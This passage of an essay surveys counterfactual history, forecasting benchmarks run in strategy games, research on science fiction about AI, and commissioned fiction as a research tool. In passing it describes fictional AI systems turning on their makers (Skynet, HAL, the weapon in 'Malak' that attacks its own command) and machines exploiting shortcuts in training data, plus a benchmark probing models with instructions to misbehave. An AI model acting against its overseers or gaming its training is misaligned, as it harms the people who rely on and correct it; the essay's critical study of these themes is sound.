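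Taken literally, the compressed crisis breaks the second criterion. The crisis can't be over in 31 hours if Soviet freighters still need days to cross the Atlantic and leaders still need hours to write and translate letters. It makes more sense to suppose that the crisis still lasts 13 days while weapons technology advances as much as it normally would in 130. This version is less dramatic and probably more relevant to AI. If a government took two years to pass a law, the technology it was regulating would have changed as much as it normally does in twenty.

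This scenario changes so much history that nobody could say what the 1930s would have been like. It is still useful because the argument depends on only one mechanism, the gap between the pace of invention and the pace of decisions. Readers can dispute that mechanism directly, for example by pointing out that AI might also speed up some decisions by drafting laws or checking whether a rival is keeping a treaty.

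### Technologies that nobody built

Virmajoki and Laakkonen write that atomic weapons were "inevitable" after the scientific breakthroughs, though elsewhere they insist that innovation follows no fixed path. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, examines this kind of inevitability in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He collects cases in which governments or scientists held back a technology they could have pursued. He argues that we probably underestimate how often this happens, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces.

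Some made-up figures show how large the error could be. Suppose inventors could have built 40 powerful technologies, and societies held back ten of them. If historians know about all 30 that went ahead but only two of the ten that didn't, restraint will seem to have happened in about 6 percent of cases (two of 32), when the true rate is 25 percent (ten of 40).

Each case also depends on a counterfactual, because it counts as restraint only if someone would otherwise have built the technology. Sweden is a good example. It worked towards an atomic bomb in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s, although it had the scientists and the industry to continue. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after years of work, but missiles and ordinary aircraft were already doing the job, so it might well have cancelled the project even if nobody had worried about the risks. A base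 rate for restraint that includes both cases is little help in predicting whether governments would hold back AI, which has many eager buyers.

### Too many variables, and too much hope

Many academic historians think counterfactual history is a waste of time. The social historian E. P. Thompson called counterfactuals "unhistorical shit", according to History News Network's *So Ductile Is History in the Hands of Man!* In his 2013 book *Altered Pasts*, Richard Evans argues that history has too many variables for anyone to write a serious alternative to it, and that the further a story moves from its starting point, the less the facts constrain it.

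Evans also suspects that people turn to these stories for comfort. One of his main targets is Niall Ferguson, who argued that if Britain had let Germany win the First World War, Europe might have escaped fascism and communism and the British Empire would have survived. The suspicion also fits much older examples, such as the history Louis-Napoléon Geoffroy-Château published in 1836, in which Napoleon conquers Russia, England and the rest of Europe. Publishers reprinted it several times while Napoleon's nephew was emperor.

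A Reddit forum for historical what-ifs, with 165,000 members, has banned questions about the last 20 years because they kept turning into arguments about current politics. Almost all of modern AI was developed within that period, so the ban would cover most counterfactuals about it.

The literary scholar Catherine Gallagher replies that critics have confused two activities. One changes a single event to reach a more glorious future, as Geoffroy-Château did. The other keeps many possible outcomes in view in order to judge the real one. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz did the second when he wrote that a critic of a commander must consider everything that might have happened as well as what did. Isaac D'Israeli, an English essayist of the same period, used unrealised events to show that outcomes look inevitable mainly because we know them. (He imagined a Muslim Britain in which men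 wore turbans and combed their beards.)

Gallagher's distinction answers the objection that counterfactuals are wishful thinking better than the objection that they involve too many variables. Clausewitz's critic has to consider what a general could have done on one afternoon, with most of the relevant facts on record, while Ferguson has to work out what would have happened across a whole continent over thirty years. Evans is right about long counterfactuals like Ferguson's, but his objection has little force against short ones, which historians need if they want to say that anyone made a mistake. A counterfactual about AI should therefore stay close to the event it changes. We can say something sensible about how OpenAI's rivals would have behaved over the following six months if it had delayed ChatGPT's release, but very little about who would be leading in 2040.

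Neville Morley's *Counterfactualism and Anticipation* (2018) concludes, more modestly, that the main purpose of counterfactuals is to show the limits of forecasting, not to improve it. Tetlock is slightly more optimistic, because he thinks people who notice how debatable their causal assumptions are tend to become better calibrated. This is plausible, though in some experiments imagining alternatives has also led people to judge them more probable than they could be.

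### Can anyone keep score?

Nobody can check a counterfactual against the historical record, because it describes events that did not happen. One substitute is to check whether people's beliefs about the past fit their beliefs about the future. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, called this a silver standard because there is no gold standard. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, sorted expert opinion into four schools, and estimated what probability each school would give to five possible futures. Then they imagined four changes to the past and estimated the probabilities again.

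The changes made surprisingly little difference. The most worried school wanted Taiwan to spend much more on its own defence. Yet if Taiwan had done so for years, this school's estimate of the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years would have fallen only from 39 to 32 percent. If the United States had never invaded Iraq and Afghanistan, the estimate would have fallen by about three points. Events that experts call turning points may therefore affect their view of the future less than they suppose. However, the figures are the researchers' guesses about what each school believes, and they call the work a pilot. Even a perfect version would measure the consistency of people's beliefs rather than their accuracy.

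The other substitute is a world that can be run twice. The 1996 volume that contains Tetlock and Belkin's criteria already had a chapter on rerunning history by computer. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, later built a programme called FOCUS around the idea. Intelligence agencies constantly draw lessons such as "we would have seen this coming if we had checked our assumptions". According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly any research had measured whether such lessons were correct.

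FOCUS used the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which players lead peoples such as the Incas or the Swedes through thousands of years of invention, trade and war. Tetlock, whose team competed in the programme, says the game resembles the real world in that it is complex, early events limit later ones, and chance plays a part. The organisers could go back to an earlier point in a game, change something and see what followed. Competitors had to predict what the change would do, for example whether two civilisations would go to war.

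IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in the simulations and that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary of the programme gives no figures for the improvement. Scoblic and colleagues say that research in simulated worlds has supported the view that good forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. Neither claim shows that practice in a game helps with real events. Tetlock calls the step from the game to the real world a "leap of faith", and says that the ultimate validation would be for participants to return to the real world and reason better about it.

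### Forecasting in Freeciv

A newer project has published numbers, though for AI systems rather than analysts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. It stops each game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a report, with maps and about 300 lines of tables in the printed example. The forecaster then answers questions about turns 90 to 270. A typical question is whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then plays on and scores the answers immediately.

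The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions drawn from 11 worlds. Lee and colleagues grade forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Lee and colleagues report nine AI models in detail. The best, GPT-5.1, scored 0.220, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.313 (lower is better). The nine models averaged 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at the longest range, 210 turns ahead, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. They made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports. They were also far too confident about money. In a related analysis of one model,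 about half the treasuries at the longest ranges ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10 percent chance of falling below. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

For the counterfactual questions, Lee and colleagues copy a saved game at turn 60, change one thing and let the copy run. In one trial they make a civilisation a republic, and in the other they add 500 gold to its treasury. Both changes fully meet Tetlock and Belkin's standards of a clear change and a small rewrite, because the original and the copy are otherwise identical at the start.

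All nine models showed a gain, apparently from taking the change into account, of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. To check that the models weren't just reacting to the word "if", Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, whereas the switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. So the content of the condition mattered, but this doesn't show how well the model understood what a republic would do.

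Chance is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a war breaks out in 40 percent of games without the extra gold and in 50 percent of games with it. If the two copies run independently, only the world with the gold will have a war in 30 percent of pairs (0.5 × 0.6). Only the world without it will have a war in 20 percent (0.5 × 0.4), which would make the gold seem to prevent war. In the other half of pairs, the two worlds match. One pair of games is therefore weak evidence of the gold's effect. Lee and colleagues propose running each world many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs, which would solve this problem but is impossible for historians.

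Across 30 models, scores in Freeciv correlated moderately with scores on a benchmark of real-world questions. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This may only show that more capable models do better at most things. People have barely been tested. In a pilot, ten participants answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were about as good as giving every answer equal probability.

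FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses real events instead. Its benchmark has 1,907 resolved questions, which an AI system answers using only web pages saved before the outcome. This avoids the artificial rules of a game, but it can score answers only against what actually happened.

Freeciv resembles history in having rivals, scarce money and long chains of consequences, but it differs most in the respects that matter for forecasting AI. Its computer players follow fixed rules, so they can't invent a new kind of treaty after a scare, as Virmajoki and Laakkonen imagine the governments of the 1930s doing. Its inventions also come from a list the designers wrote in advance, so a forecaster in Freeciv can look up what a technology will do before anyone has it. That was impossible with fission in 1934 and is impossible with superintelligence now.

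## What does science fiction about AI tell us?

Critics can't apply most of the tests for counterfactuals to stories set in the future, because real history doesn't constrain those stories. But researchers can count what thousands of them have in common, and so learn what people have imagined about AI and what they have left out.

### Turning stories into data

Researchers study a body of fiction by choosing the works, deciding which features to record, checking that different readers record them the same way, and then counting. The choice of works matters most. If someone found a revolt in 30 of the 50 highest-earning robot films, that would show what big studios like to make, but a list of prize-winning novels might give a very different figure.

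For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues chose works with seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers. They looked for a spread of dates and media, and for works that had influenced society or contained an unusual machine. When several works had similar machines, they chose the original. They ended up with 115 fictional AI systems, from a cyborg in a Czech story of 1912 to an AI controlled by slime mould in a Japanese story of 2019.

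These rules are good for finding the range of machines writers have imagined, but not for measuring how common each kind is, because the list would include the Terminator only once even if forty films copied it.

The next step is a coding scheme, a set of instructions for turning a description into a number. Osawa and colleagues rated each machine on features such as friendliness, consciousness, language and likeness to a human, using five steps from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped machine, for example, got 0.25 for likeness to a human. Two experts did the rating. Because two raters will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

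κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Osawa and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86. If both raters used all five steps equally often, they would agree 20 percent of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean that they agreed about 89 percent of the time. Such high agreement shows that they understood the scale in the same way, but not that the scale captures what matters in a story.

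A statistical program then grouped machines with similar ratings, which produced four types:

| Type | Typical machine | Example | 1912–1945 | 1946–1995 | 1996–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Looks and talks like a person | Astro Boy | 7 | 32 | 7 |
| Buddy | A conscious vehicle or tool that works with people | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 2 | 19 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | A networked system that runs buildings or whole societies | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 0 | 14 | 11 |
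| Machine | An inflexible device with one task | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The scheme classifies HAL as a "buddy", even though he kills most of his crew, because it records what a machine is like and very little of the plot.

Human-like machines make up 32 of the 74 works from the middle period but only 7 of the 29 most recent ones, while infrastructure's share has doubled. This shift is plausibly a response to computer networks, but the numbers are small. The paper's text also gives 37 works after 1995, not 29, so the trend is only rough.

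The most surprising result is the machines' high average friendliness, about 0.73 out of 1 across all 115. The experts' choices may have raised this figure, but it is still evidence against the idea that fictional AI is nearly always hostile. Researchers seem to remember the friendly machines too. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analysed 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian.

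### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal started from themes instead of features. They drew on about 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and argued that English-language Western stories about AI contain four hopes, each paired with a fear. What people must do to fulfil the hope also makes the fear possible:

| Hope | Fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive | Inhumanity: they become more machine than human | "Upgrade Day": a man's mind goes into a robot body after his death, and he is enslaved |
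| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | *WALL-E*: people drift about on a spaceship while machines do everything |
| Gratification: AI meets every desire | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | *Her*: a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: AI gives a country military power | Uprising: the AI turns on its makers | *The Terminator*: a defence network starts a nuclear war |

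The pairs explain why utopias and dystopias about AI so often contain the same inventions. But the categories are broad enough to fit almost any story in which a machine does something people want, and they can't show what the stories leave out. For example, a bank's AI system that unfairly refuses loans to people from one district doesn't clearly fit any of the four fears.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey in which 1,078 people in the United Kingdom read a one-sentence version of each hope and fear. More than half had heard of ease and obsolescence, and 44 percent had heard of an uprising, but only 13 percent had heard of inhumanity. Ease and immortality were the only two that excited more people than they worried. The sentence for gratification described AI as "the perfect friend", but 30 percent of respondents were concerned about it and only 11 percent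 were excited. This supports the claim that people see something to fear in what is presented as a hope.

The survey provides less evidence about where these feelings come from. Before reading the sentences, 622 people described AI in their own words, and only 14 of them mentioned fiction. The results also date from before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI system.

### Beyond Hollywood

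Cave and Dihal's four pairs describe only one tradition. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection they later edited, covers how people elsewhere see intelligent machines. Japan has one of the richest of these other traditions, and 55 of the 115 machines in Osawa and colleagues' study first appeared there. The AI system in Shin'ichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970) resembles the internet much more closely than most Hollywood robots resemble any real technology. It runs on a building's telephone network, where it makes recommendations and supports an economy based on ratings.

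In Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, an attractive humanoid is the visible part of a much larger system that predicts what people will do and manipulates them. Osawa and colleagues recommend the book for thinking about the ethics of AI. They may be right, but Hase co-wrote their paper, so the recommendation isn't independent.

We can't tell from the study whether machines in Japanese fiction are friendlier than those in American fiction, because it pools works from the two countries. A fair comparison would require choosing works from each country by the same rule and having raters from both countries score all of them. The study also includes only eight works from other countries.

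Such a sample can miss views like the one in "Yat Madit" (2020), by the Ugandan writer Dilman Dila. Western critics usually treat it as a fault when nobody can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. A character in the story sees it as a protection, because people can't corrupt a system whose language they can't understand. The argument is doubtful, since someone can still control what goes into the system, but it is a real alternative to the usual view.

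### Avin's four distortions

Avin argues that fiction is a poor guide to AI because it has to entertain, faces pressure to give AI a body, lacks diversity, and has limited accountability.

Writers have a financial incentive to include conflict because audiences enjoy it. The high friendliness scores suggest that this incentive distorts the plots of stories about AI more than the kinds of AI characters in them. For example, a film about a spaceship computer that has been helpful for years will focus on the one week when it is not helpful.

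The evidence for the pressure to give AI a body is stronger. In three of Osawa and colleagues' four types, the average score for having a physical presence is above 0.9, and even in the fourth, infrastructure, it is 0.61. Film-makers' need for something to show on screen can't be the whole explanation, because 93 of the 115 machines first appeared in novels. Readers may also find it easier to follow a character with a body. In the British survey, a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots.

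On diversity, Avin grants that science fiction has given marginalised writers a voice, but most people's attention goes to a few very popular works. Far more people know *The Terminator* than Dila's story, even though the story is available to anyone.

Science fiction writers face limited accountability because audiences and critics rarely judge a story by how well it prepares people for the future. A novelist who misdescribes a technology may lose no readers, especially if the readers share the misconception. Recent fiction about machine learning is a good test of how much this limited accountability matters.

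### What fiction missed about machine learning

Engineers build nearly all of today's AI with machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules they write out. They often start with random numbers, run data through the system, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly. After a huge number of adjustments, the system works, but its behaviour depends heavily on the data, and even experts find it hard to say why it gives a particular answer.

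Fiction did anticipate some of the results. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a networked home computer begins answering any question people ask, including how to get away with murder. Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) argues that today's debates about machine intelligence and consciousness are not new in fiction. The debates are indeed old, but writers can raise questions about conscious machines without knowing how to build one.

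Osawa and colleagues suggest rating real AI systems on the same scales as fictional ones. A chatbot in 2026 would score close to 1 for language and network connection, high for range of abilities, and close to 0 for having a body. The fictional type closest to this is infrastructure, which accounts for only 25 of the 115 machines. The human type is almost twice as common, and its machines talk very well but average only 0.41 for range of abilities. Most writers therefore gave their talking machines a body and a much narrower range of abilities than real ones have.

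*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (Walton, 2024) reviewed recent fiction, mainly short stories from the previous ten years. Many writers were still asking twentieth-century questions, such as whether a machine can feel, love or rebel. They wrote much less about training data, data centres' energy use, or how automated decisions can worsen existing inequalities. Stories that dealt with such effects often blamed "the algorithm" or "the platform" and didn't mention AI.

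Some writers who used ideas from machine learning got them wrong. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model contains the complete text of everything it was trained on. Real models can memorise some passages, but they don't generally store their training texts word for word. Walton argues that many readers already believe that models do this, so the story confirms a mistake it could have made them question.

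Walton also criticises Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara to find out how she works. Klara can explain herself, so Walton thinks she is hard to understand only in the way people are. This criticism looks weaker now that chatbots also explain themselves fluently, because we can't assume that their explanations describe the computation that produced their answers.

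There are good exceptions. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) warns about trainers who ignore signs that a machine has found a shortcut in its data instead of learning the real task. Walton finds some of the most striking counterexamples in China, including stories by Xia Jia and Mu Ming. *AI 2041* pairs Chen Qiufan's stories about subjects such as deepfakes and smart insurance with essays by the technologist Kai-Fu Lee. Walton thinks Lee's enthusiasm blunts the stories' criticism.

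Walton compares science fiction about AI to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field and corrects people who have. The comparison fits Walton's examples, but Walton chose them and didn't count how many other stories fit, so we can't tell how typical they are. Walton also treats stories of revolt largely as a distraction from the harm AI does now, which is a judgement about which dangers matter most. A writer with outdated ideas about how machines learn could still be right that people might lose control of them.

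### A shortage of good futures

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people use these stories. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest who were not taking science or technology courses, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

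Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." For the bad future, students described machine dictatorships or wars with robots, and some just named a film. Their descriptions of a good future were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes, and seldom drew on a film. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

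Most of the students didn't expect the films to come true. They typically thought the stories exaggerated a real problem, and put the most extreme versions 100 to 200 years away. Students in the second group, many of whom had used tools such as ChatGPT, relied less on films and worried more about misinformation and jobs.

Vicsek and Pinter blame the gap on a shortage of positive stories. The interviews only partly support this, because they included no comparison group that had grown up with different fiction. Bad futures may also be easier to describe, regardless of what people watch. One robot army is enough to ruin a society, but a good society needs courts, schools, jobs and much else to work at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly couldn't write a convincing better ending for *AI 2027*, although they know far more about AI than the students do.

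Judging by the friendliness scores, science fiction also seems to lack good societies more than good machines. Astro Boy is kind and brave, but his adventures teach readers very little about how a country with powerful AI should share its wealth. To address this, Vicsek and Pinter propose backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. If the group wants everyone to work three days a week by 2045, for example, it has to decide who will cover people's pay for the two days they no longer work.

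### The argument against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that this is a mistake even if nobody thinks the stories are true. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for a story.

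It is easy to underestimate how much studios' choice of scripts affects what we see in films. One of the Budapest students said that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control. Suppose this is right, and that writers offered the studios 100 scripts with a robot revolt and 400 without one, of which the studios filmed 80 and 20. Four-fifths of the films would then contain a revolt, though only a fifth of the scripts did. Even the fraction of scripts is no evidence of how often real robots would revolt, because the writers made the stories up, and watching more films doesn't help.

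A novelist also usually has to decide what a superintelligent machine would want, while a forecaster can say that she has no idea. If the novelist chooses hatred of humans and a discussion starts from that choice, people may argue about whether machines will hate us and never ask whether hatred would affect what the machines do.

But a story can still state a problem, or supply a counterexample to a general claim as the earlier one about the obedience test does, without being a sample of anything. Isaac Asimov's robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless this would cause harm, and must otherwise protect themselves. These laws sound sensible, but most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. Readers can work out such cases for themselves, such as a robot that stops people from climbing mountains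 because it can't let anyone come to harm.

Peter Watts's story "Malak" (2010) also challenges the belief that only a conscious machine could turn on its makers. In the story, an autonomous weapon with no feelings or self-awareness reinterprets its mission and attacks its own high command. Anyone who thinks a lack of consciousness makes weapons safe has to explain what would stop a real one from doing the same.

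The argument against fictional evidence also applies to people who dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film, since a film about a robot revolt is not evidence for or against a real one. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people can dismiss real concerns about AI in this way.

### Turning stories into a test

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used fiction as a source of problems on a large scale. The project, from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, turned the decisions of fictional machines into test questions in four steps:

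1. A language model listed works in which an AI system or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision. There were 824, including 95 scientific books.
2. For each work, the model listed the moments of decision, described the situation and what the machine did, and invented better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers.
3. The model also wrote rules that would prevent the bad decisions. The researchers combined some of these into "constitutions", lists of rules that an AI system receives along with each question.
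4. People judged which answers were acceptable for a small part of the set, 264 answers to 51 questions.

One question puts the AI system in the position of WALL-E, a rubbish-collecting robot on an abandoned Earth, who has just found a green shoot in an old boot. The options included crushing the shoot and keeping the boot. The human judges agreed that he should keep the shoot safe and carry on working.

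The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement 21.2 percent of the time. Google's Gemini model matched it 79.4 percent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 percent with one. When Sermanet and colleagues gave the model instructions meant to make it behave badly, it still scored about 92 percent with a constitution. The paper gives two different scores without one, 23.3 and 51.3 percent, so it isn't clear how much the constitution helped in this test.

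The contrast between 21.2 and 95.8 percent is less impressive than it looks. Each question contains only one decision from the original story, so the lower figure is based on at most 51 decisions, and writers often build a story around a machine's worst decision. The higher figure comes mostly from easy cases, such as whether Skynet should start a nuclear war, because an answer counted only if the human judges agreed about it. The model without a constitution scored 79.4 percent, which is a little worrying because it disagreed with people on about a fifth of the answers they had found clear.

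The questions also come from the language model's memory of the works, not from the works themselves, and Sermanet and colleagues admit that it made mistakes. In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself, but in the question it wants to preserve life on Earth. Sermanet and colleagues reply that an invented dilemma can be as good a test as the original. This is reasonable for a test of judgement, but it means we can't learn much about science fiction from the benchmark.

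The need to entertain also affects the rules. One rule based on *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", forbids a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". That makes sense in a play about a war between robots and humans, but few people would want it in a robot that helps in a hospital. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had a language model look for ethical problems in the rules and amend them. Their constitutions were also among the best on another benchmark, which uses real images and hospital injury reports and so gives better evidence that the rules are useful outside fiction.

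A high score on SciFi-Benchmark shows that a model can recognise what people approve of when given a description of the situation and a list of options, but good behaviour takes more than this. HAL, the computer that refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could probably have picked the right answer on such a test. To find out what a model would do, researchers have to give it a task and some real control, let it discover for itself that someone could get hurt, and see whether it stops.

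## Can new fiction be used to study AI's effects?

Someone who wants to know how schools might change when AI marks homework may find it quicker to ask people to write a story about it than to search for one in published novels. The request can specify the technology, the date and the kind of main character. Researchers, armed forces and a consumer organisation have commissioned such stories, and some experimenters also place participants in a story and record what they do.

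Such an exercise could produce ideas nobody had before, change what participants think, lead to better decisions, or anticipate something that later happens. Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, to show that a workshop changed people's views, its organisers have to know what they thought beforehand.

### Stories written to order

Finn's Center for Science and the Imagination has a set procedure, which he describes in Issues in Science and Technology:

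1. Small teams, which may include engineers, social scientists, artists and fiction writers, spend a day or two choosing the big ideas that will shape a future. One example is a city like Phoenix that has switched to renewable energy by 2050.
2. They add a timeline, important people and places, and points of friction, and sometimes sketch characters and a plot.
3. Within a few weeks, each participant typically contributes a story, an essay or a piece of art.
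4. The centre edits the results into a book or something similar.

The centre also commissions stories from professional writers and asks an expert to write an essay responding to each one. One of these pairings led to the connection in robotics law that Ryan Calo credited to a story.

As with scenario scrutiny, the procedure should help mainly because fiction writers have to be specific. Someone writing about a nurse in a hospital where AI chooses which patients to treat first has to decide whether she can overrule the system, and who gets the blame if she does and the patient dies.

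Finn says that the centre's most important results are people who come to see their work differently, but he supports this only with anecdotes. In one, he helped run a workshop for N Square, a group that tries to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. The experts there found it almost impossible to imagine a world without these weapons. After several years of work with futurists and writers, N Square reorganised itself around a broader project on global security. We can't tell whether it would have done so anyway, or whether the decision was a good one. A fairer test would send a randomly chosen half of a group of experts to a workshop and compare both halves' plans afterwards, much as researchers have tested scenario planning on managers.

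Armed forces commission fiction too. *Science fiction for hire* (Marshall, Jennings and Anderton, 2023) describes several such projects. Joanne Anderton, a science fiction author, wrote near-future scenarios about drones for Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre. France's Defence Innovation Agency hired a team of science fiction writers, known as the Red Team, to encourage innovation and head off future threats. Much of the team's work is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it anticipated anything or improved any decision.

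Marshall and colleagues argue that when fiction is written for a client, technology gets more attention, the tone becomes rational and restrained, and the characters matter less. They see similar effects in *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a commercial thriller about a war with China. One reviewer thought the novel lacked passion. Finn holds that people think better about the future when they can feel it, so if military fiction leaves out most of the feeling, it should provide little of that benefit. But *Ghost Fleet* also has notes that link its inventions to real research. These may be more useful to a military planner than a moving story, because the planner can look up whether anyone is building the weapons described.

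The client also chooses the subject. An agency that asks for stories about threats will get them even if the threats are unlikely, and a writer who needs the next commission may hesitate to describe a new drone as a waste of money. Commissioned stories are therefore a particularly bad guide to how likely a danger is.

### Stories as survey answers

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected stories from 156 residents of the European Union instead of hiring a few professionals. A third took part as ordinary news consumers, a third had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and the rest worked in information technology. Each earned £11 for a story of about 300 words on how generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, could harm the news. The story had to be set five years ahead in the participant's own country, with a main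 character from the participant's group.

An obvious danger was that people would let a chatbot write the story. The researchers blocked pasting and looked for four warning signs:

- a detection program put the chance of AI authorship at 50 percent or more
- the participant wrote the story in under 20 minutes
- the participant spent less than two minutes on the instructions
- the story read like ChatGPT to the researchers

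They removed 17 stories with at least two of these signs, and another 20 that were off the subject, which left 119.

Two of the researchers each coded the same 30 stories and agreed on a set of categories, and one of them then coded the rest. They found ten kinds of harm. Nearly every story involved worse journalism, and fake news and lost jobs were also common. News consumers wrote most about harm to people's well-being, such as depression after online harassment, while hacking mainly concerned the technology workers. Each group contributed only 35 to 43 stories, but the differences between groups are some evidence that asking several kinds of people brings in more ideas than asking one.

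The stories are weaker evidence of what people would have worried about unprompted. Before writing, participants could read a description of generative AI that listed inaccuracy and bias among its limitations, and inaccuracy was one of the most common concerns in their stories. Kieslich and colleagues also asked participants to write only about harms, so the stories can't show whether people expect AI to do more harm than good.

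Later work uses a language model to write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) compare a future without a certain law to one with it. The model writes a short story about a harm, then rewrites it as if the law were in force. One such law requires news publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. Using a model is much cheaper than paying people, but the outcome of each story is invented, as in any fiction, so the stories can't show whether real readers would use the tools.

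Researchers have also written many stories themselves. *Imagining the future of artificial intelligence in education* (2024) reviewed 100 of these, mostly from recent journals and edited books. In one, a teacher blinks twice to send his students' work to a personal "GPT-15", which returns grades and comments. In another, an AI system puts a boy in classes that match his level, so physical education and art are the only classes he is sure to share with children his own age.

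The review sorted the stories into four themes: the design of education, ethical problems such as bias and surveillance, effects on human relationships, and damage to the environment. It then compared them with existing research and called the results "fairly conservative". Most of the writers illustrated arguments education researchers were already having, and most stayed close to the present. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes fiction will produce new ideas.

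The method may be partly to blame, because sorting stories into broad themes removes the details, where a new idea could easily be. The choice of writers probably matters more. Education researchers know the existing arguments about AI in education better than almost anyone, which makes it harder for them to write about anything else.

### A novel as a workbook

Krishna and Ianniello (2026), in *Beyond ‘The Circle’*, used a published novel to get people to write something new. They chose Dave Eggers's *The Circle* (2013), in which a technology company's ideal of openness turns into total surveillance. Participants worked through the exercise alone on a shared online whiteboard, which took about two hours:

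1. They read background material about the novel.
2. They picked one of six themes, such as privacy or corporate power, and read extracts about it.
3. They chose a way of interpreting the extracts, such as a postcolonial or psychoanalytic one.
4. They listed what holds society back from the past, what pushes it in the present and what draws it towards the future, first for the novel and then for the real world.
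5. They wrote a very short story, a poem or a provocation that challenged the direction in which the novel's world was heading.
6. They filled in a short survey about the workshop.

Only six people took part, four of them from education. In their writing, they called for technology that supports human relationships, control shared between people and machines, and more privacy. Krishna and Ianniello see this as a challenge to dominant ideas about technology. But they had given participants a frightening novel about surveillance and then asked them to resist its direction, so a wish for more privacy is roughly what we should expect.

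Krishna and Ianniello didn't measure participants' views before and after the workshop, so we don't know whether it changed anyone's mind. One participant described using the method in teaching, which suggests satisfaction. They reasonably describe the study as a proof of concept and the method as better suited to early reflection than to policy recommendations or judgements about a particular technology.

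### Science fiction science

*The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), published in *Nature*, is an ambitious proposal for measuring such things. It starts from a familiar problem in regulation. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is also when we know least about what it will do. Rahwan and his colleagues ask readers to imagine that psychologists had built a mock social network before any real one existed. While there was still time to change the design, the psychologists might have noticed that participants felt worse when they compared themselves with people who seemed better off.

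Their method is to simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, place people in different versions of the future, and measure what they think and do. Their main example is their own research on self-driving cars from 2016 onwards. The early studies used short written descriptions of an accident in which the car can't avoid hurting somebody, such as when it must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The researchers gave different groups of participants different imaginary regulations for such cars. They asked whether participants would support a government that introduced the regulation, and whether they would buy a car that followed it.

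As citizens, respondents wanted self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that put the passenger first. If a government required cars to save the most lives, it might therefore put people off buying them. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, the lost sales could lead to more deaths than the rule prevented.

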